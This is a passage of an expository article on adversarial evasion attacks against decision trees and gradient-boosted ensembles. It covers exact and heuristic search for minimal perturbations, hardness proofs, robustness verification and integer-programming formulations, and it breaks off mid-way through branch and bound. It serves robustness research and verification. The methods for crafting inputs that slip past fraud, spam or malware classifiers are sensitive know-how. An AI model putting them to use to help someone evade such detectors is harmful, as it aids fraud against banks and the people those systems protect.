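# Exact and Heuristic Evasion Attacks on Decision Trees and Boosted Tree Ensembles

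## Tree ensembles and the evasion problem

An evasion attack changes an input, usually slightly, so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't alter the classifier itself. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks, which can mislabel a picture after a change too faint for a person to notice. Decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees are also vulnerable, but the standard attacks on neural networks follow the model's gradient, and tree models have no useful gradient. Attackers instead use integer programming, discrete search or repeated queries. Some of these methods can also prove that no small attack exists.

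Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph began the systematic study of evasion attacks on tree ensembles with *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016; first version circulated in 2015). They knew of only one earlier paper that attacked tree ensembles, in which Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find malicious PDF files that evade a detector.

Tree models deserve attention because they are used for many decisions about tabular data (rows and columns, such as card payments or loan applications). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI use cases. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, came second with 10%. A third of the firms used AI of some kind to detect fraud. Researchers have also tested boosted trees for credit scoring, for example on 20,000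 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe (Alcarva, 2026, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*). In spam and malware detection, attackers earn money when the filter makes a mistake.

Tree ensembles have recently lost some of their lead in tabular prediction. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as the main tool for the task, but its model, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables, beats tuned pipelines on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranked 37 methods on the same benchmark, and the best tree ensemble came twelfth. Other comparisons are more favorable to trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a near three-way tie on 1,815 datasets, with boosted trees doing best on 31.6% of them, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and the pretrained model TabPFN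 on 34.5%. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that trees and conventional deep learning still lead on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on data where the test rows come from people or institutions absent from the training set. These results don't suggest that fraud and credit systems will soon stop using trees.

### A single tree and its boxes

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature, that is, one number in the input, with a fixed threshold, and the answer picks the branch. The walk starts at the top test, the root, and stops at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Here is a small tree for inputs with two features, a and b:

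- if a < 4, the output is −1;
- if a ≥ 4 and b < 3.5, the output is +2;
- if a ≥ 4 and b ≥ 3.5, the output is −2.

The inputs that reach a given leaf fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a box when there are more than two features, called the leaf box. Most methods in this field work on leaf boxes rather than on individual inputs. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute them. The root's box is the whole space, with every feature ranging from −∞ to ∞. Each test splits one interval of the box at the threshold and leaves the other intervals unchanged. The "yes" branch of a < 4 gets the box with a below 4, and the "no" branch gets the box with a at 4 or above. The test b < 3.5 splits only the "no" branch's box. No input with a < 4 meets a test on b, so the −1 leaf's box is unbounded in b.

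A tree could in principle test several features at once, but its cuts would then be slanted and its regions would not be boxes. Kantchelian and colleagues leave such trees out and note that ensembles rarely contain them, partly because building them takes a lot of computation.

### Adding trees together

A tree ensemble is a set of trees whose outputs combine into one prediction. The two common kinds are gradient-boosted ensembles and random forests. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, training each to correct the errors in the summed output of the earlier trees. Its best-known implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random sample of the data, then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote.

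Once training is over, the difference hardly matters to an attacker. Chen and colleagues handle both kinds by adding up the leaf values and taking the sign. A forest that averages probabilities fits this rule if one subtracts a half from every leaf, since the average exceeds a half exactly when the shifted values sum to more than zero. Problems with more than two classes need more trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) attacks a digit recogniser that has 200 trees for each of the ten digits.

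In symbols, an ensemble of K trees computes f(x) = T₁(x) + … + T_K(x), and it predicts class 1 when f(x) > 0 and class −1 otherwise. The example for the rest of this discussion has three trees. Tree 3 is the one above. The other two have a single test each:

- Tree 1 gives −2 if a < 5, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if b < 4, and +2 otherwise.

The input under attack is x = (3, 3), meaning a = 3 and b = 3. The three trees give −2, −1 and −1, so f(x) = −4 and the prediction is class −1, which we take to be correct. The thresholds cut the plane into a grid, and the sum is constant in every cell:

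| | a < 4 | 4 ≤ a < 5 | a ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b < 3.5** | −4 | −1 | **+2** |
| **3.5 ≤ b < 4** | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| **b ≥ 4** | −1 | −2 | **+1** |

Only two cells are positive, both with a ≥ 5, and a strip with value −2 separates them. The two −4 cells on the left form one region, because the only test at 3.5 is in tree 3 and is reached only when a ≥ 4.

Each region corresponds to a leaf tuple, which consists of one leaf from every tree. For x, these are the leaves with boxes a < 5, b < 4 and a < 4. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 tuples here but only eight regions, because no input reaches all the leaves of the other four tuples. One of those four takes the highest leaf of every tree, which would give 1 + 2 + 2 = +5, but tree 2 outputs +2 only when b ≥ 4 and tree 3 only when b < 3.5. A tuple is valid if some input reaches all its leaves, meaning that the leaf boxes have a point in common.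 *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) calls a valid tuple an output configuration, while *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) uses "path combination" for any tuple, valid or not.

Chen and colleagues prove that a tuple is valid exactly when every two of its boxes overlap, so validity can be checked pair by pair. Pairwise overlap guarantees that boxes have a common point because it does so for intervals on a line. If every two intervals overlap, the largest left endpoint lies below the smallest right endpoint, and every point between them belongs to all the intervals. Applying this to each feature in turn gives a point common to all the boxes. The result does not hold for shapes in general, since three circles can overlap in pairs without having a common point.

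An ensemble of K trees with N leaves each has N^K tuples, so even a hundred trees with eight leaves each give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why gradient attacks fail

An attacker of a neural network usually starts from its gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if each input number moved a little. The attacker takes a small step in the most damaging direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. An attacker who can't see inside the network can often estimate the gradient well enough by nudging the input and measuring the change in the score.

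Neither version works on the example. The sum is −4 at (3, 3) and still −4 at (3.01, 3) and (3.9, 3.9). A tree ensemble is a step function, constant inside each region with jumps at the borders. Its gradient is zero inside the regions and undefined at the borders, so an attacker who follows it does not move the input.

Class 1 begins two units to the right of x regardless of the gradient, so the flatness does not protect the model. But it does remove the gradient an attacker would normally follow, and the jumps between flat regions are a poor substitute because they need not form a consistent slope. Moving right from x, the sum rises from −4 to −1 to +2, but moving up along the line a = 5, it falls from +2 to −2 and then rises to +1. Zhang and colleagues add that the flat regions can be large, so a method that takes small steps through continuous space wastes most of them inside one region.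 They search over leaf tuples instead.

### The smallest evasion

Kantchelian and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Write c(x) for the predicted class and d(x, x′) for the distance between the original input and the changed one. Then the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The minimal evading perturbation, r*, is the smallest distance from an input x at which an attacker can evade the model. A large r* means the attacker must change the input a lot, so r* measures how robust the model is at x. Its value depends on the input, and a model can have a large r* at one test point and a tiny one at another.

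The solution depends on the distance d. The literature mostly uses four distances, which the table below compares for the example. The last two columns give the distance from x to the nearest point of each positive cell.

| Distance | What it measures | To (5, 3) | To (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, Σ\|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| | 2 | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
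| L∞ | largest single change, max\|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| | 2 | 2 |

The nearest evasion is (5, 3). Both positive cells require a ≥ 5, so every evading input must raise a by at least 2, and (5, 3) raises it by exactly 2 and leaves b unchanged. Hence r* = 2 in L1, L2 and L∞. Under L∞, the point (5, 4) is equally near, because that norm measures only the largest change, so b can also change by up to 2 without increasing the distance.

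The four norms favour different attacks. L0 favours changing very few features, however large the changes. L1 also favours changing few features but penalises the size of each change, while L2 favours smaller changes spread over more features. L∞ favours small changes to all features at once. Kantchelian and colleagues observe that for binary features, L1 and L2 reduce to L0, while L∞ is useless because any change has size 1.

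They use d to measure the attacker's effort, and their L0 version allows a separate weight for each feature. This is still a strong simplification, because it adds up the effort feature by feature and the basic problem lets every feature change independently of the rest. Pixels can change independently, but the features of a loan application or a program file mostly can't, so a vector that fools the model may correspond to no real application or file. The units also matter. A change of 2 means something different for a person's age in years than for an income in pounds, so L1, L2 and L∞ make sense only after sensible rescaling.

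Leaf boxes turn this into a finite problem. The prediction is constant inside the common box of a valid tuple, so only the sign of the tuple's sum and the box's distance from x matter. For each feature, the required change is zero if x lies in the box's interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearer end. The chosen norm combines these changes into a distance. Zhang and colleagues note that this computation takes time proportional to the number of features. So r* is the smallest such distance over all valid tuples whose sum has the wrong sign. However, there can be very many valid tuples, and for large ensembles there is probably no way to avoid this difficulty in general, because the problem is NP-hard.

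The attacker in the example can stop at exactly a = 5, because the test is a < 5 and 5 fails it. Going back from (5, 3) to class −1, any a below 5 works, so the distance can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by moving past the threshold by a guard value of 0.0001. Chen and colleagues send an input that equals the threshold down the other branch, so the same problem arises when crossing in the opposite direction.

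### What the attacker can see

The attacker's search method depends on access to the model, and the literature distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including every test, threshold and leaf value. A score-based attacker can submit inputs and see the numerical score. A hard-label attacker can submit inputs but sees only the predicted class.

Suppose each attacker considers raising a from 3 to 4. The white-box attacker can calculate the result without querying the model. The score-based attacker sees the sum rise from −4 to −1 and has a reason to keep going. The hard-label attacker sees class −1 before and after, and learns only that 4 is not enough to change the class.

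Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on what the attacker knows, because they wanted to measure the robustness of the model itself rather than that of the secrecy around it. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) likewise evaluates its models against a white-box attacker using an exact integer program. The other two levels of attacker knowledge are closer to that of a fraudster probing a bank's system from outside.

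### Bounds from above and below

Computing r* exactly can take too long, and a practical alternative is to bound it from above and below. Chen and colleagues describe how attacks and verifiers provide these bounds. An attack finds an evading input, and the distance to that input is an upper bound on r*. A verifier proves that no evading input exists within some distance, which gives a lower bound.

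Suppose an attacker finds the point (6, 4) in the example. The sum there is +1, and the L∞ distance from x is 3, so r* ≤ 3. A verifier then checks every input within L∞ distance 1.5 of x, which is the square where a and b both run from 1.5 to 4.5. The square touches five of the regions in the table, all with a < 5, and the highest sum among them is −1. It therefore contains no evasion, so 1.5 < r* ≤ 3. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between the two bounds narrows them toward the true value of 2. This binary search is why much of the verification literature addresses the yes-or-no question of whether an evading input exists within distance ε of x.

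A failed attack does not prove that an input is robust, since a better attacker might have succeeded. Whether a verifier's failure to certify an input proves anything depends on the kind of verifier. A verifier is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed and sometimes return "unknown", which is not evidence that an attack exists.

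As with a single input, attacks and verifiers bound robustness on a whole test set from opposite sides. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly even under the worst change of a stated size. If an attack of that size breaks 40% of the inputs, robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a sound verifier certifies 45% as both correct and safe, robust accuracy is at least 45%. The remaining 15% have been neither broken nor certified.

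## How hard it is to find the smallest evasion

A large ensemble has far more leaf tuples than a computer could check, but this alone does not make r* hard to find. A road network also has an astronomical number of routes, and a navigation app still finds the shortest one quickly because it can discard most of them without examining them. A similar shortcut probably does not exist for every tree ensemble, because the problem is NP-complete. In this context, an algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" (here, an evading input), and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms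 for them all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### Turning a logic puzzle into an ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding the smallest evasion is hard by translating 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "p or not-q or r". The ensemble has one feature per variable, with a value above 0.5 standing for "true", and one tree per clause, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one setting of those variables makes the clause false (in the example, p false, q true and r false), so exactly one path through the tree corresponds to a false clause. That path ends in a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and the tree's other leaves have value +1.

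An assignment that satisfies every clause gets +1 from each of the m trees, so the sum is m. If any clause is false, its tree gives −m and the others add at most m − 1, so the sum is −1 or lower. Therefore, some input gets a positive score exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This argument does not depend on the distance d, because it is already hard to tell whether the ensemble puts any input, at any distance, in class 1. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) bases many of its hardness proofs on much the same question, whether a model gives every input the same class. The trees in the construction also have only three tests each, so keeping trees shallow does not make the problem easy. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) states this explicitly for L0, where finding the fewest features to change stays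 NP-complete even when every tree has constant size.

The problem stays hard even when the model's owner already knows inputs in both classes, as is normally the case from the training data. Suppose the ensemble gets one more tree, which tests a single new feature and outputs 0 if it is below 1,000 and m² + 1 otherwise. The clause trees always sum to at least −m², so every input with the new feature at 1,000 or more is in class 1. Now take the input with all features at 0, assuming it doesn't already solve the puzzle. Under L∞, r* is at most 1 if the puzzle has a solution and exactly 1,000 if it has none. An algorithm that came within a factor of 999 of the true r* would tell these cases apart, so even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. Raising the threshold above 1,000 extends this result to still rougher approximations.

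Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove a similar result for a related objective. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant, for example, the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Finding that change is the same kind of minimisation problem the attacker faces. They analyse a version with binary features, where the objective is a penalty for the change plus a squared error for missing the desired output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the number of nodes and p is any polynomial. Their proof also uses one tree per clause. A false clause makes the error so large that any answer within the allowed factor must satisfy all the clauses.

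### Single trees, few trees and few features

Some restricted models have fast exact algorithms, and which ones do often depends on the norm. In the table, a stump is a tree with a single test, and a large-spread ensemble is one in which the thresholds of different trees are far apart.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
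| Large-spread, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | linear time | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The smallest evasion of a single tree is easy to find because the attacker has to reach only one leaf. Chen and colleagues compute the distance from x to the box of every leaf with a different class and take the smallest. Tree 3 of the running example has one positive leaf, with a ≥ 4 and b < 3.5. The nearest point to (3, 3) in that box is (4, 3), so r* for this tree is 1. Each test changes the box in only one feature, so the algorithm can update the distance as it descends the tree, and the running time is proportional to the number of nodes. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method from L∞ to the other norms.

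The distances for single trees don't combine into a distance for the ensemble. Tree 2 alone also has r* = 1, because raising b to 4 flips it. But if an attacker makes both this change and the one that flips tree 3, the input becomes (4, 4). Tree 3 gives −2 there because its positive leaf requires b < 3.5, so raising b undoes its flip. An exact algorithm for ensembles has to keep track of all such conflicts.

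Exact verification can still take polynomial time if there are few trees or few features. Chen and colleagues show that it takes at most min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features. The n^K term is the number of leaf tuples. They derive the other term from a graph that links overlapping leaf boxes, but a grid can also illustrate it. Each box has two ends along each feature, so the Kn boxes cut every axis into at most about 2Kn intervals. These intervals form a grid like the one for the three-tree example, and it is enough to check each cell once. With two features and a hundred trees of eight leaves each, this means about 2.6 million cells instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰ tuples. With 20 features, the grid bound rises to about 10⁶⁴, so it is of little use for a typical loan application.

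For L0, Bassan and colleagues report that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of trees, K. This is strong evidence that no algorithm can take K out of the exponent and run in some function of K times a fixed power of the model's size. With ten trees of a thousand leaves each, for example, 2^K × n is about a million, while n^K is 10³⁰. If every tree has at most a constant number of leaves, n^K depends on K alone, so the difficulty comes only from the number of trees. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones, which makes boosted ensembles difficult because they commonly have hundreds of trees.

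Limiting how many features the attacker may change doesn't make the problem much easier either. An algorithm can try every set of k of the d features, but the number of sets grows roughly as d^k. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is also W[1]-hard in k for majority-vote tree ensembles, even when the trees have constant size.

### Stumps and shared budgets

Boosted stumps are a more useful easy case, because they can have any number of trees and features. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, observe that a sum of stumps splits into separate sums, one for each feature. Under L∞, changing one feature leaves the budget for the others intact, so the worst total is the sum of the worst values for the individual features:

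min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σₖ gₖ(xₖ + δₖ) = Σₖ min over |δₖ| ≤ ε of gₖ(xₖ + δₖ),

where gₖ is the sum of all stumps that test feature k, with its sign set so that lower values favour the attacker. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds, walks through those within reach and keeps the best value it finds. With T stumps this takes O(T log T) time, mostly for the sorting, and the answer is exact.

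Trees 1 and 2 of the example are stumps, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of 2 can treat them separately, raising a to 5 for the first and b to 4 for the second. Tree 3 makes the best value of b depend on a. When a is 5, raising b from 3 to 4 adds 3 to the output of tree 2 but subtracts 4 from the output of tree 3.

The L0 case is also easy for stumps. Wang and colleagues calculate the largest possible damage from each feature, sort the features by damage and pick the top k, where k is the number of features the attacker may change.

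L1 and L2 are harder than L∞ because the features share a budget, so changing one feature leaves less for the others. Suppose three stumps, each on its own feature, give an input a score of 8. Moving feature 1 by 4 lowers the score by 6, and moving either feature 2 or feature 3 by 3 lowers it by 4. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 4 can make all three changes, but an attacker with an L1 budget of 6 cannot. Feature 1 gives the largest drop per unit, but changing it first leaves the score at 2 and only 2 units of budget, too few to change another feature. The only successful attack changes features 2 and 3, which uses all 6 units and brings the score to 0, which counts as class −1.

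The knapsack problem, which is also NP-complete, asks whether some selection from a list of items has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. Wang and colleagues turn each item into a stump on its own feature. Crossing the stump's threshold requires changing the feature by the item's weight, and it lowers the score by the item's value. The score starts at D and the attacker's L1 budget is C, so an evasion within the budget exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. For L2, the distances to the thresholds are the square roots of the weights, and the budget is the square root of C, because L2 adds up squares. The same idea works for every Lp norm with 0 < p < ∞.

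Knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems. If the size of each change is a whole number, an algorithm can take the features one at a time and record, for each total change so far, the lowest score an attacker could reach. The table has one entry for each feature and each possible total, so this pseudo-polynomial method is fast unless the budget is a very large number. Changes to real-valued features have fractional sizes, which Wang and colleagues round in the attacker's favour, so their verifier is sound but incomplete. General tree ensembles allow no exact pseudo-polynomial method unless P = NP, because the 3-SAT construction is hard even though it uses no number larger than m.

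### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

An alternative to finding better algorithms is to train models that avoid the hard cases. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) proposes large-spread ensembles for this purpose. In such an ensemble, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's budget. A feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree, because the attacker can only move it within a window of width 2k. The smallest attacks on different trees change different features, so they cannot undo each other the way the changes for trees 2 and 3 did above.

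The three-tree example has thresholds at 4 and 5 for a, and at 3.5 and 4 for b. The smaller gap is 0.5, so the ensemble is large-spread only for k below 0.25, far less than its r* of 2. An L0 attacker can move a feature any distance, so no gap is wide enough, and an ensemble is large-spread only if no two trees share a feature.

Verification is simple if the trees vote by majority. For each tree, the algorithm finds the smallest perturbation that flips its vote. It then sorts these perturbations by size and combines the smallest ones until they cover a majority of the trees. Their sizes add up under L0 and L1, while under L∞ only the largest counts. If the result exceeds k, the input is robust. No knapsack problem arises, because every vote counts the same and the attacker should always choose the smallest perturbations. With N nodes and m trees, this takes O(N + m log m) time for any of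 the norms.

In boosted ensembles the trees contribute different amounts, so the perturbation needed to reach a leaf and the leaf's effect on the prediction both matter again. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that L∞ verification still takes linear time, since the attacker can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree. For L1 and L2, the method multiplies the perturbation sizes by a power of ten to make them whole numbers, then uses a knapsack table like the one for stumps, with at most one leaf per tree.

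They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for L1 unless P = NP. Their proof starts from subset sum, which asks whether some of a given set of positive integers add up to exactly G. Each integer s becomes a stump on its own feature, which outputs 0 up to the threshold s and s beyond it. All features start just above zero, the attacker has an L1 budget of G, and the score must reach at least G to change the class. Pushing a feature past its threshold therefore uses almost exactly as much of the budget as it adds to the score. The chosen integers must add up to at least G to change the class, and the budget keeps their sum below G + 1, so an attack exists only if they add up to exactly G. A similar construction works for L2. The stumps in the knapsack proof of Wang and colleagues also use a separate feature each, so they were already large-spread.

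The theorem also lists L0 as NP-hard, which appears to be a mistake. The proof creates s separate features for each integer s, which can make the ensemble exponentially larger than the original problem. An L0 budget also never needs to exceed the number of features, so the knapsack table stays small and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

For majority voting, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues tested how the large-spread restriction affects accuracy by comparing large-spread ensembles with ordinary random forests on two image datasets, a web spam dataset and a malware dataset called REWEMA. In most settings, the large-spread ensembles were at most 0.03 less accurate. On handwritten digits, with 101 trees and an L∞ budget of 0.015, they lost no accuracy, and robust accuracy rose from between 0.62 and 0.72 to 0.94. On REWEMA, with the same budget and number of trees, robust accuracy rose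 from 0.78 to 0.88, but ordinary accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

Part of the loss may come from how they build the ensembles. Picking a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is itself NP-hard, and in their tests any two trees of an ordinary forest had thresholds too close together. Their algorithm therefore picks trees with few conflicts and pushes the remaining thresholds apart by random amounts. For the boosted version, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues changed LightGBM so that later trees avoid thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. Accuracy stayed the same in all their L∞ tests and fell by at most 0.03 under L0 and L1. They suggest that boosting handles the spacing requirement better because each new tree can make up for the weaknesses of the earlier ones. Robust accuracy did not always improve, and on clothing images with an L1 budget of 0.15 it fell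 from 0.72 to 0.66.

These experiments use attacks with L∞ budgets of at most 0.03. Andriushchenko and Hein test their own models on handwritten digits at 0.3, with features scaled from 0 to 1. A large-spread ensemble for that budget would need gaps of more than 0.6 between different trees' thresholds on the same pixel, so at most two trees could test each pixel. The method looks practical for small changes, but it would severely restrict a model built to withstand attacks of 0.3.

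### Trained models and the worst case

Tree ensembles are not unusually hard to analyse. Artelt and colleagues report in their survey that the smallest change is easy to compute for single decision trees, perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) and models whose output only rises with each feature. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with the standard ReLU units. Most of these results assume binary features, and all concern the worst case. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on the average case.

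NP-completeness means that some ensembles are hard, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that ordinary boosted trees and random forests may be easy to evade in practice. The 3-SAT ensembles in their proof have leaf values that a learning algorithm would be unlikely to produce. The measured difficulty varies widely. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues ran SILVA, an exact verifier for L∞, on 500 images from each of two datasets. It needed at most 4 seconds in total for the handwritten digits but up to 3,448 seconds for the clothing images, and they have no clear explanation for the difference.

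The hardness is also more of a problem for the defender than for the attacker. A spammer needs a message that gets through, and it rarely matters whether a smaller change would have worked. One evading input is enough to show that a model is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the model once. A proof of robustness has to rule out evasion at every valid leaf tuple within the allowed distance, and for some ensembles there is probably no short proof. When an exact solver runs out of time on such a model, the defender has no certificate, while an attacker using a quick heuristic may already have found an evading input.

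## Exact smallest evasions by integer programming

NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every ensemble, but solvers can still find the exact r* for many trained ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for the smallest evasion as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle such programs, and they have become much faster. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) cites a 2012 estimate that the work needed to solve the same problem had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹.

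### Variables for tests and leaves

An input affects the ensemble's output only through the outcomes of the tests, so the program describes the changed input x′ by those outcomes instead of its coordinates. Each distinct test gets a binary variable, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. The three-tree example has four such variables: p₁ for a < 4, p₂ for a < 5, q₁ for b < 3.5 and q₂ for b < 4. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. A feature whose only values are 0 and 1 needs one variable, because every threshold between 0 and 1 splits it the same way.

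Any number below 4 is also below 5, so some combinations of outcomes are impossible. The constraints p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂ exclude them. In general, if the K tests on a feature are sorted by threshold, their variables must satisfy p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. This leaves K + 1 combinations, one for each interval into which the thresholds divide the feature. The constraints also keep the trees consistent with each other. Tree 1 tests a at 5 and tree 3 tests it at 4, so without p₁ ≤ p₂ the program could treat a as below 4 in tree 3 but not below 5 in tree 1.

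Each leaf also gets a variable, which should be 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. In the example these are:

- u₁ and u₂ for tree 1, with leaf values −2 and +1;
- v₁ and v₂ for tree 2, with leaf values −1 and +2;
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ for tree 3, with leaf values −1, +2 and −2.

The leaf variables of each tree must sum to 1. Further constraints tie them to the tests. At the root, the test variable equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "yes" side, so tree 3 has p₁ = w₁ and 1 − p₁ = w₂ + w₃. Tests further down get inequalities instead:

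w₂ ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − w₃.

If w₂ is 1, q₁ must be 1, and if w₃ is 1, q₁ must be 0. If a < 4, x′ never reaches this test, so w₂ and w₃ are both 0 and q₁ can take either value. Equalities like those at the root would require q₁ to be 0 and 1 at once, which would wrongly exclude every input with a < 4.

Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, because the constraints force them to be 0 or 1 once every test variable is. Each test on the path of x′ down the tree sets the leaf variables on the side x′ does not take to 0. Only the leaf that x′ reaches is left, and its variable must be 1 because the leaf variables of a tree must sum to 1. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) proves this for a nearly identical program that finds the input with the highest predicted value, such as the most profitable set of prices. Keeping the leaf variables continuous saves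 time, because the solver then has to search over 0-or-1 values only for the test variables.

The last constraint requires a misclassification. The score of x′ is the sum of each leaf variable times its leaf value, and for an input in class −1 it must be at least 0. Solvers can't enforce a strict inequality, so unless one adds a small margin, the constraint also allows a score of exactly 0, which still counts as class −1. The example doesn't need the margin because none of its cells has a score of 0.

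### The distance as a linear objective

The program has no variable for the value of a, but the test variables determine which interval it lies in, so we can calculate the distance from the original value to that interval. Starting from a = 3, the L1 cost is 0 for a < 4, 1 for the interval from 4 to 5, and 2 from 5 upwards. The expression 2 − p₁ − p₂ gives these values. K thresholds create K + 1 intervals, which give K + 1 equations for K weights and a constant. These equations can be solved one after another.

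The other norms need different weights. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, because squares add up feature by feature. Because L∞ is a maximum rather than a sum, it needs one extra variable, t, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

| Norm | Objective for the example | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (1 − p₁) + (1 − q₁) | 1 |
| L1 | (2 − p₁ − p₂) + (1 − 0.5q₁ − 0.5q₂) | 2 |
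| L2, squared | (4 − p₁ − 3p₂) + (1 − 0.25q₁ − 0.75q₂) | 4 |
| L∞ | t, with 2 − p₁ − p₂ ≤ t and 1 − 0.5q₁ − 0.5q₂ ≤ t | 2 |

Intervals are open at their upper end, so a downward move into one has no exact minimum cost. The program instead uses the distance to the upper end plus the guard value of 0.0001. From (6, 2), which is in class 1, the smallest move back to class −1 lowers a to just below 5, at a cost of 1.0001. Kantchelian and colleagues chose a guard value about equal to the solver's numerical tolerance.

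### The complete program

For the input (3, 3) and the L1 norm, the program is:

minimise (2 − p₁ − p₂) + (1 − 0.5q₁ − 0.5q₂)

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂ (order of the thresholds);
- u₁ + u₂ = 1, v₁ + v₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 (one leaf per tree);
- u₁ = p₂ = 1 − u₂, v₁ = q₂ = 1 − v₂ and w₁ = p₁ = 1 − (w₂ + w₃) (roots);
- w₂ ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − w₃ (the lower test of tree 3);
- −2u₁ + u₂ − v₁ + 2v₂ − w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ ≥ 0 (misclassification);
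- p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ are 0 or 1, and all leaf variables lie between 0 and 1.

The order constraints allow three settings for the p variables and three for the q variables, so one can check all nine combinations by hand. Only two meet the misclassification constraint. The first, p₁ = p₂ = 0 and q₁ = q₂ = 1, sends x′ to the leaves u₂, v₁ and w₂, giving a score of 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 and an objective value of 2. The second sets all four variables to 0, giving a score of 1 and an objective value of 3. The optimum is therefore 2, and the nearest point with the first combination's test outcomes is (5, 3).

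The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the ensemble's size. With more than two classes, one can solve a separate program for each wrong class and keep the smallest evasion. Constraints between features are also easy to add, such as requiring that exactly one of several binary features equals 1.

### Branch and bound

Solvers first let the test variables take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This turns the MILP into a linear program, called its linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve. Every solution of the MILP also satisfies the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is a lower bound on r*, or on its square for L2.

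In the example, the L1 relaxation has an optimum of 4/3, which it reaches at p₁ = p₂ = 1/3 and q₁ = q₂ = 1. No real input passes a third of a test, so the solver branches. It picks a fractional variable, say p₂, and solves the relaxation again with p₂ fixed at 0 and then at 1:

- If p₂ = 0, the order constraint makes p₁ = 0 as well. The best solution has q₁ = q₂ = 1 and costs 2. All its test variables are whole numbers, so it is a real evasion.
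- If p₂ = 1, tree 1 gives −2, and the highest score the relaxation can reach is −1. This branch contains no evasion.

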